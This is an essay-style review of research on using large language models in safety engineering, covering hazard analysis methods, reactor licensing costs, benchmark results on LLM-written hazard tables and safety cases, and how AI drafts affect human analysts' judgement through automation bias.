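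Mylius extends the argument to core analysis. He writes about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, and uses the example of an LLM agent that might leak an AI company's secret code. He argues that STPA divides an analysis into well-defined subtasks and records how each result follows from earlier ones. This makes it more practical to give subtasks to LLMs and check their work later than in an open-ended discussion among experts. Human safety teams are expensive and need specialists, so handing part of the process to LLMs would allow more analysis and might help safety work keep up with AI development.

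This is a reasonable case for trying. Mylius acknowledges that Graydon and Lehman (2025) consider LLM-generated safety arguments experimental until research has validated them, but he expects newer reasoning models to improve reliability. Still, the extra analysis is valuable only if it is good enough, and if an LLM fills in a thousand subtasks, the same scarce specialists have a thousand results to check.

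Using AI only for auxiliary work can also give analysts more time for core analysis. In the 400-hour example, it frees 100 hours. If the company gives those hours to its analysts instead of finishing earlier, core analysis grows from 240 to 340 hours, or by 42%, at the original cost. It is doubtful that companies under pressure to shorten schedules would do this.

### What holds up a reactor licence

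Reactor licensing is a good test of the claim that analysis is too slow, because the regulator publishes its exchanges with applicants. In a paper led by Argonne National Laboratory, *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to classify 1,236 documents on advanced reactors and found that 69% were responses to the NRC's formal questions. One company, NuScale, received over 4,000 such questions about its design and spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on its application.

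Dave and colleagues infer that AI agents could settle many questions directly, because 95% of the documents had no blocking issue, such as waiting for guidance from the NRC or data from a supplier. But an unblocked question can still be difficult. In their own cost model, 12% of the questions are routine queries that take 2 hours each, 57% are complex engineering questions that take 120 hours each, and 7% involve novel methods and take 240 hours each. Multiplying the shares by the hours shows that routine queries account for about 0.3% of the labour, and the complex and novel questions for about 96%.

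These numbers suggest that clerical help alone will not make licensing cheap. They are a reason to lift the restriction if AI can do the difficult part of the work, but some of that work is physics calculations, which Dave and colleagues say an LLM cannot shorten.

Dave and colleagues also model a review in which both sides use AI to draft but exchange documents as they do now. This halves the review time, from 42 months today to 21, but reduces the cost by only 17 to 38%. The slowest chain of questions in this model lasts 441 days, not counting six months of preparation. They attribute 210 of those days to formal handling between the organisations, 126 to human review and 105 to engineering computation. The AI writes each draft within six hours, while the computation runs, so faster drafting would not shorten the review.

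Formal handling has little to do with whether people or AI identify the hazards. The paper therefore proposes a protocol through which the two sides' AI agents exchange information and people sign the binding steps. It projects savings of 50 to 77% and a 15-month review. The NRC has already cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for some actions on operating reactors by improving its procedures without AI. So part of the delay that people blame on careful analysis is administrative, although critics would say that some of the exchange is safety work.

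NuScale's experience also supports the worry about design changes. The company redesigned the valves of its emergency cooling system while the NRC was reviewing them, which led to extensive rework for both. Faster analysis would have shortened each round of rework, and finding the problem earlier might have avoided it.

The projected savings depend on the baseline. In slides titled *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) compares a modelled cost of $28 million with the $500 million that NuScale spent, a reduction of 94%. The paper compares the same $28 million with a baseline of $89 million for answering the questions, a reduction of 68%. The paper's comparison is fairer because both figures cover the same work.

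The model by Dave and colleagues assumes that, for complex questions, AI drafting removes between 25 and 55% of the work inside each organisation. They support their estimates with studies of other jobs, including one in which programmers finished a coding task 55.8% faster and another in which consultants worked 25% faster. Neither job involves searching for hazards that nobody has listed yet. The 60% cut in core hours in the 400-hour example is larger than any of these rates. Butsch's manufacturing case is closer to the task, but the LLM workflow there produced a less complete analysis than experts did alone, so some of the time saved may have come from not looking for the remaining hazards.

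## How well does AI do the core analysis, and does it find hazards that people miss?

LLMs can fill in a plausible hazard analysis within minutes, but in most tests much of what they wrote was wrong or useless. Keeping AI out of the core analysis lowers its quality if an LLM would have found real hazards that experts missed, but few of the tests show whether LLMs found any. Even the incomplete analysis in Butsch's manufacturing case could have contained some such hazards.

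Suppose the care robot's analysts list 20 hazards and an LLM, working separately, lists 30. Fifteen of the LLM's hazards match the analysts' list, 3 are real hazards that the analysts missed, and 12 are wrong or irrelevant. A researcher who scores the LLM against the analysts' list would report that it found 75% of the hazards. That figure helps a company decide whether AI could replace its analysts, but it doesn't include the 3 extra hazards that the company would miss by keeping AI out of the core analysis. If the company did use AI there, someone would have to read and reject the 12 false alarms.

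### Tests with early chatbots

In one of the first tests, described in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. One question was whether switching on the heating element too early could make the water hotter than 90°C. The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, classed every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

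Siddique cites their finding that 64% of the answers contained at least some useful information. However, 59% of the answers contained something incorrect. By number of words, 35% of the text was useful, 38% was correct but not useful, and most of the rest was incorrect. The incorrect share rose from 11% of the words for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although incoming water can cool it. An analyst who accepted this might not ask what happens if the valve stays shut while the heater is on.

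The experiment could not show whether ChatGPT would find hazards that people had missed, because Diemert and Weber chose the dangerous events and told it that there were no others. When they left out that statement in preliminary trials, ChatGPT brought up further events, such as the water in the tank freezing. Freezing may have been a false alarm, since they described the simplest heater's surroundings as above 0°C. They also report that reading ChatGPT's reasons made them think critically and often led them to insights that were not in the answer, a benefit that their percentages don't measure.

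Siddique reports a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions that the more capable ChatGPT-4 generated in an STPA still needed expert correction. This matters because STPA can produce many entries. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives the example of a small system with 20 commands, which can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios for how they could cause a loss. If half of the 80 need correction, experts have to read all 80 to find the 40 they must fix.

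In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on STPA and concluded that its results might be inadequate without human intervention. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (2024), reply that chatbots are designed for human intervention, so it makes more sense to ask how they can help. They tried using a chatbot for FRAM (functional resonance analysis method), which models how everyday work varies and how those variations affect one another. Their example was the process for getting an emergency CT scan in an English hospital.

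Google's Bard listed eight steps between the request for a scan and the radiologist's report, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. When Sujan and colleagues pointed out the gap, Bard added three steps, including assigning a porter. Bard also attributed variation mainly to errors, misunderstandings and people not following protocols, which was a less obvious fault. A radiologist has to choose between assessing new requests and reporting on finished scans, so a request may wait even though nobody has made a mistake. One of the researchers knew the process, which made it easier to see what was missing. The researchers did not set out to measure Bard's performance, and they would have needed a separate human analysis to know whether it had found anything new.

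### Worksheets that look like an expert's

An AI's hazard analysis can resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of an industrial process and had each produce HAZOP worksheets. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Siddique cites the validity figures but attributes them to Qi and colleagues.

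A similarity score can miss such errors because a valid scenario and an invalid one can differ by a single word, as near-duplicate hazards can. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the rates Lee and colleagues found, roughly 7 to 13 of those would be valid, and an expert would have to reject more than 20. The proposed safeguards relied heavily on procedures, such as telling staff to check something, with little variety in other kinds of protection.

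Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither LLM applied systems thinking, which means considering how the parts of a system and the people in it affect one another. They also failed to follow up on their own earlier answers, which is a serious fault in STPA because each step builds on the one before. If an LLM lists "the patient is unsupported" as a hazard but leaves it out when it examines the robot's commands, the analysis never explains how that hazard could arise.

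The kind of hazard an LLM misses matters as well as the number. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which proposes a way to use LLMs for medical devices, warns that they may miss rare, indirect or interaction-based scenarios that can cause severe harm, and may produce duplicates and generic failures instead. If that is right, LLMs do best on common hazards, which experienced analysts would usually list anyway. A close match between an LLM's list and an expert's would then exaggerate how much the LLM could add.

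Some researchers nevertheless see promise in using AI for parts of the core analysis. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had LLMs such as ChatGPT identify failures, fill in FMEA tables and propose mitigations for six consumer products. Siddique's summary is that the LLMs were adequate at creative hazard identification but weak at risk assessment that depends on numbers. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (2025), Seldon compared LLM-generated hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with the work of experienced engineers on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon concludes that LLMs show promise for improving documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer. Much of that is auxiliary work, so supporters of the restriction could cite the paper.

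The lack of an answer key also affects how researchers design their tests. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, built a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At five minutes a row, an expert would need nearly 17 hours to check them. Liang and Sin had too few real industrial HAZOPs to validate the workflow against, so they compared versions of it and asked experts for a qualitative assessment. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, asked experts on a portable water production system to review an LLM's analysis of that system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Expert review is better suited to finding new hazards than a similarity score, because an expert can accept an entry that no existing list includes.

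### Newer models and risk ratings

Most of these models are now old. Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, used the more recent Claude Opus 4.1 to assess how operators might fail during a steam-generator tube rupture at a nuclear plant, and had two experts review the result. Claude had also generated the accident scenarios, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would notice omissions in a description of a real plant.

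Wu and colleagues published a much larger test in September 2026. They tested nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 cases from safety workshops in the car industry. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car producing unrequested drive force, but in different traffic and weather. The LLMs received three worked examples, then described the hazardous event, named the people at risk and rated the danger.

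With the worked examples alone, all nine LLMs scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to harm was 0.2. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally did well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that 0.2. The low score may partly reflect unfair grading, since another LLM compared the answers with the engineers' text, which may include details the models were not given, such as the slope in the downhill example.

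The models also did poorly at assigning integrity levels. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which counts rare levels as heavily as common ones and equals 1 when every answer is right. GPT-5.5 did best, with 0.261. A program with a few fixed rules, such as rating severity at the maximum whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171. The program beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at assigning the integrity level, and 13 of the 18 at rating how easily people could avoid the harm.

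Asking the LLMs to write out their reasoning first made them much more likely to wrongly rate a hazard as needing no integrity level, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. With the worked examples alone, they made this mistake for 14.9% of the more serious hazards. When they also had to write out their reasoning, the share rose to 41%. For hazards at the most serious level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An engineer who accepted those ratings would remove safety requirements from cars that need them.

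A company that looked only at the share of correct answers could miss this. With written reasoning, one of the Qwen models improved from 24% correct to 53%, the best result. This is probably because many cases in the data need no integrity level, so an LLM that gives this answer more often is right more often, even as it underrates more of the dangerous cases.

It is hard to say how people would have done on the same test. Two engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed about 90% of the time, but checking answers is easier than producing them. People who rate risks separately can differ widely, as the radiotherapy staff did. Still, the gap between 53% and 90% is wide enough that the LLMs were probably worse than engineers at this task. Because Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction and treated the engineers' answers as correct, the test could not show whether an LLM would find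 a hazard the engineers had missed.

### Safety cases and counter-arguments

Writing a safety case is a different task from looking for hazards, and an LLM that writes persuasively could make a weak argument look stronger than it is.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, NASA, 2025) surveyed 14 works on using LLMs to write assurance arguments, find objections to them or translate them into formal notation. Eight of the works tested these uses, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that the tests had not shown that they work. Some researchers had quizzed LLMs about the notation for safety arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Others had checked whether an LLM could reproduce an argument that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman object that the LLM may have seen those examples in training, and that small academic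 examples leave out much of what real certification requires.

Graydon and Lehman also doubt that LLMs would save much work, because they think the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, and automation can only remove some of the typing. This seems too strong, because if an LLM raises a valid objection that the engineers had missed, it has saved them some of the thinking as well. Experiments, which Graydon and Lehman also call for, are needed to show whether this happens often enough to make LLMs worth using.

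The evidence on writing safety cases is modest. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo complete templates based on earlier successful cases. The LLMs produced cases that followed the templates, but struggled with some of the relationships between elements. Odu and colleagues judged that LLMs still fell short of human experts and recommended a semi-automatic approach.

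Reviewing safety cases may suit LLMs better, since people find it hard to do thoroughly. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages, and reviewers of long cases may check the presentation more than the argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the LLMs sometimes invented things or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a company can't tell from those scores how many real flaws its own reviewers would have overlooked.

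In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) came closer to measuring this. They asked GPT-3.5 for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. For example, the claim that a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission may be false if the battery monitor is inaccurate. They tested GPT-3.5 on two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. In both, it fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed and missed fewer than 15%. Those it missed included challenges to unstated assumptions, such as whether the collider's engineers were monitoring the right signal.

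When the team asked GPT-3.5 for more counter-arguments about the drone battery, it gave five valid ones that were missing from the human list of 20. These were a faulty component draining power, an outside emergency that prolongs the flight, a missed waypoint, repeated attempts to recover a lost GPS signal, and interference that the drone has to keep dodging. The LLM's example of interference was an attack by birds, which Gohar and Lutz say is dangerous and happens quite often. All five are ways for a drone to run out of power in the air, so they would also belong in a hazard analysis. The objection that an LLM may have memorised its answers is weaker here, because the team had only recently created the drone's safety case.

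### What the extra hazards are worth

The five counter-arguments are encouraging, especially from such an old model, but they come from a fragment of a safety case with only six claims. A member of the team wrote the human list, and the researchers judged which additions were valid themselves. They mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, but don't say how many there were. Five valid additions would be a much weaker result among two hundred suggestions than among ten.

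The tests with the most detailed results mostly scored other things.

| Test | Models | Subject | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | GPT-3 | Water heater | Useful and incorrect text |
| Gohar and Lutz | GPT-3.5 | Collider protection and drone battery | Matches with known counter-arguments, and valid additions for the drone |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Safety cases from three fields | Quality of review comments |
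| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemini | Industrial process | Similarity to an expert worksheet, validity of scenarios and diversity of safeguards |
| Wu and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.5 | Unwanted drive force in cars | Agreement with engineers |

The more false alarms an LLM raises, the more time a company spends on review for each real hazard it finds. In the 400-hour example, the care robot's analysts spent 15 hours reviewing an LLM's suggestions about what they had missed, which would be enough for 60 suggestions at 15 minutes each. If 3 of them are real hazards, the company has spent 5 hours per hazard, which is worthwhile if one of them would have broken a patient's hip. If none is real, the company has lost 15 hours, and its analysts may read the next batch less carefully.

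AI assistance also has to be compared with other ways of finding the same hazards. A HAZOP of the MIRAS robot, done without AI, found ten hazards that an earlier workshop had missed. A drone pilot might have identified birds as a hazard. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if LLMs absorb common patterns of objections from their training data, engineers could get the same help from a checklist. Restricting AI to auxiliary roles lowers the quality of the analysis only if AI finds hazards that people would still miss after spending the same extra time on a second method or a better checklist.

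### Will better models settle the matter?

Most of this evidence concerns models that few people would choose today. GPT-3's mistakes about a water heater don't justify the restriction, and in the Idaho comparison newer models avoided the false leak rate that an older one had introduced. But progress on one task doesn't guarantee progress on another. GPT-5.5 is several generations newer than GPT-3.5, and it still did badly on the car industry's risk ratings. That result covers only one malfunction and simple prompts, so a newer model, or one with better access to engineering data, might do well.

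Siddique doubts that more information would be enough. He argues that engineers develop experience, an understanding of the setting and judgement as they see how their predictions turn out, and that whether AI can approximate these qualities is an open question. But incident reports record some of that experience, and an LLM can draw on more reports than any engineer could read. The bird attack suggests that broad knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of experience.

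Better models would also make the lack of a complete list of real hazards a bigger problem. Suppose an LLM lists all 20 of the analysts' hazards for the care robot and 3 real ones that they missed. Scoring it against the analysts' list would count those 3 as false alarms and rank it below an LLM that listed only the 20. As LLMs improve, more of their apparent errors will be hazards that the analysts missed, so agreement with the analysts' list will become a less useful measure of performance.

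Incident records can partly solve this problem because they can reveal gaps in a human analysis, as they did in the hospital study by Shebl and colleagues. A researcher could give an LLM the description of a similar process, then count how many such gaps it fills and how many of its other suggestions experts reject. The incidents would have to be too recent to appear in the LLM's training data, and the test would still miss hazards that had not yet caused an incident. For comparison, a second team without AI should get as many hours to look for gaps as the experts spend reviewing the LLM's suggestions. If that team filled as many gaps as the LLM, a company could keep AI out of the core analysis without finding fewer of those hazards.

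## What happens to analysts' judgement when AI goes first?

Most tests of AI in safety analysis score what an LLM writes on its own. In AI-first review, the result also depends on how the draft affects the people who check it. Suppose the care robot's analysts would have found 20 hazards by themselves. If they instead read an AI draft with 15 and add only 2, the final list is three hazards shorter.

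Siddique calls this narrowing of people's thinking the competence shadow. He says that when analysts start from an AI draft, they work within its categories, put their effort into checking what is there, and doubt findings that the AI lacks, while managers allow less time.

His account builds on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of judging for oneself. Analysts make an error of commission when they accept a wrong entry, such as a severity rating of "low" for an arm movement that could injure a patient, and an error of omission when they miss a hazard because the draft doesn't mention it. Siddique worries most about omissions, but recent experiments mostly measure commissions, probably because a researcher can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

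### The draft sets the categories

Suppose an LLM sorts the care robot's hazards under "mechanical failure", "collision" and "loss of power". An analyst can easily add a worn bearing or a blocked wheel, which fit these headings. A patient with dementia who mistakes the robot for an intruder and fights it off doesn't fit any of them. Siddique gives a similar example and argues that people who start from an LLM's draft find it harder to think of hazards that require dividing up the problem differently, even when the draft is technically sound.

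He supports this with Tversky and Kahneman's work on anchoring, which showed that people's later estimates are biased towards a first estimate. Applying this finding to a whole set of categories is plausible, but it goes beyond what they showed.

A trial with doctors gives mixed evidence. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Some saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and the others answered first. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 cases when the doctor went first, but in only 1 when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers, although it had been told to disregard them. The 1-in-29 result also suggests that doctors who had read the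 AI's list nearly always added a diagnosis of their own, so their thinking wasn't confined to it.

### Checking crowds out searching

If analysts have ten hours and an AI draft with 28 hazards, checking each hazard for 15 minutes takes seven hours and leaves three to look for others. Analysts can also tell when they have finished checking, whereas they can search for an afternoon and find nothing. Siddique estimates that engineers would spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking, but he has no measurements from safety work.

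Older research supports the general idea. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes their explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information.

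Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. If they are right, telling the care robot's analysts to be careful won't help much, because the attention they give to the 28 rows is not available for anything else.

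Reading mammograms is closer to compiling a hazard list, because the reader has to find things the software may not have marked. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. The paper also cites a population-scale result in which accuracy was 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

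Software developers review a lot of AI-written work, and their experience is less alarming. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 developers to rank eight review activities by the time they took. By their own account, the order changed substantially when AI had written the code, mainly in how they satisfied themselves that it was sound, and they ranked writing feedback lower. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers read the same Python code with or without a label attributing it to an LLM. The label led them to spend more time on the code, and they were no less thorough. But the extra time doesn't mean that they looked for what was missing from the code.

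### Doubting what the AI left out

Suppose an analyst worries that a patient will grab the care robot's arm instead of its handles, but the AI's draft doesn't mention this. She may wonder whether there is a good reason for the omission, since the LLM has processed far more safety analyses than she has. Siddique argues that analysts therefore discard some of their own findings, and that these tend to be the ones the AI could not have supplied.

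Experiments show that people can give up correct judgements when a machine's answer differs from theirs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

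| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones. If the right suggestions helped, the harm from wrong ones, compared with no suggestion, is smaller than the drop in the table.

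Automated advice has misled clinicians outside such experiments too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs.

Other professionals have been harder to sway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. This means that the experts abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. People can also be biased against AI advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found that people distrust and override algorithmic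 advice, even after hearing that it is more accurate. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Safety engineers are highly trained, so some may dismiss a good suggestion about the care robot because an LLM made it.

None of these experiments quite matches Siddique's case. The radiologists were shown a wrong answer, while the analyst only notices that a draft omits her hazard, and she can add a row without contradicting anything in the table. An omission is probably less persuasive than an explicit wrong answer, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

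### Speed and the schedule

If an LLM fills in the care robot's hazard table in ten minutes, a manager may reasonably ask why the analysts still need 40 hours. Siddique says some vendors and consultants claim AI can reduce certification effort by 60 to 80%. If the manager cuts the time to 24 hours and the table looks as complete as before, nobody notices any loss, and the next schedule is even tighter. Siddique calls this a ratchet and argues that it also worsens the other effects, because people in a hurry only check what they have been given.

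*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that after a software company told its developers to double their output with AI, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. So the company kept up by having people review a smaller share of the changes, rather than by rushing reviews. A safety team that had to keep its deadlines might similarly examine some hazards properly and others not at all.

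That company's managers had demanded more output, so the case doesn't show that fast drafts alone lead managers to shorten schedules. The evidence also only partly supports the claim that haste increases automation bias. In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure didn't change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but their estimates were further off when they did.

### When assistance helps

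Siddique's argument that AI assistance is harmful relies partly on a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, though it improved their work on other tasks. The consultants could not easily tell from the AI's answer whether a task was beyond its ability, and an analyst reading a fluent hazard table from an AI has the same difficulty.

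Results across many experiments are harder to reconcile with his account. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined over 100 studies and found that people working with AI did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came where AI was better than people, and where people were better, adding AI improved on their performance alone. People probably still do most core analysis better than LLMs, so this pattern suggests that analysts should benefit from AI.

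In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an updated version, AI agents find the studies and extract their results with minimal human involvement. It puts the average shortfall at 0.35. Neither average measures the effect of the order in which people and AI work, so analysts might benefit from asking an LLM to look for gaps rather than from reviewing its draft.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85%, those who saw them second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 8.9 points higher, which is less likely to be chance.

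The result makes sense because the AI scored 87% on its own, so a doctor who relied on it was usually right. In the HAZOP test of four LLMs that Siddique cites, fewer than 40% of the scenarios were valid, so an analyst who relied on one of those drafts would often be wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes the same pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice.

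How people use the AI also matters. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4. Everett and colleagues reused its cases and scoring in a later trial, but with an AI that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised both. That supports Siddique's view that companies should pay more attention to how they use AI than to which model they buy. However, the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with generative AI, as only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

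### What reduces the bias

The care robot's analysts could list the hazards they see themselves before they open the AI's draft. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on LLMs that defer to other software, cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance when people use AI to make decisions.

Having people answer before they see the AI's output doesn't remove the problem of over-reliance. In a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65%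 of the time.

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the LLM's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, a hazard table full of references to standards could be more dangerous than one without references if the references don't support the ratings.

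Answering first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added 57 seconds to cases of about ten and a half minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was 92 seconds once they excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. Safety analysts would need much more time, because answering first means completing the core analysis themselves. A team could instead spend half an hour listing hazards before reading the AI's draft. This would preserve the analysts' first ideas, but not those that come to them weeks into the analysis.

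An AI may also have less to add if it is given the human answer first, as the overlap between the doctors' and the AI's diagnoses suggests. The analysts could avoid this by giving the LLM only the description of the robot, so that the human and AI analyses run independently and in parallel.

Training alone does not stop faulty AI advice from impairing people's judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The group with faulty advice scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. Using the AI was optional in both groups, and NEJM Clinician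 reports that about 70% of participants used it. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

Warnings have worked somewhat better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both warnings together, so the benefit might come mainly from one of them.

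For the care robot, a traffic light could mark a doubtful severity rating but not a missing row, and it would require running and maintaining three more models. The other LLMs could be used to check whether the whole table looks complete, but if they were all trained on similar documents, they may all miss the frightened patient with dementia.

Asking the AI to explain itself is easy but seems to do little to protect analysts from its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers left many physicians' diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and showing the LLM's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *AI Consilium* mentions a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations also failed to eliminate the harm from biased advice. A likely reason, given in *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations reduce over-reliance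 when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An analyst can check an explanation of why a weak battery is dangerous, but no explanation makes it easy to check that a list of hazards is complete.

### Old lists and senior colleagues

Analysts who work without AI are also influenced by earlier analyses and by colleagues. Many would begin the care robot's analysis from the hazard list for the company's last robot. That list has its own categories and may carry over an old factory rating. In a HAZOP meeting, a junior engineer may keep quiet about a hazard that the chief engineer has just dismissed. An LLM's draft replaces these influences in some teams and adds to them in others.

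There is some evidence that advice can mislead people whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice given to doctors, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors' decisions significantly worse under either label. If the same is true of hazard analysis, the problem with AI-first review is that analysts see somebody else's answer before they have their own. A company that banned AI drafts but gave analysts last year's hazard table would still have much of that problem.

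An AI draft may still be worse than an old list. An engineer can usually find out who wrote the old list and which incidents changed it. The old list was also obviously not written for this particular robot, while an LLM's draft appears to be, so the draft gives analysts less reason to ask what is different this time. But a junior engineer may find it easier to correct an LLM than to correct the chief engineer.

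### From diagnosis to hazard analysis

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of engineers doing hazard analysis with and without an AI draft, so the evidence for the competence shadow comes from people who did other kinds of work under other conditions. Siddique himself calls for studies that measure how engineers divide their effort, which findings they keep and what they discover independently.

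The doctors in these trials worked alone, usually for minutes, on cases where experts could say which answers were good. A safety team has weeks and may visit a care home, where a nurse might mention something that isn't in the AI's draft. Its members can also correct one another, but this would be a much weaker protection if they had all read the same draft before meeting than if they arrived with different ideas.

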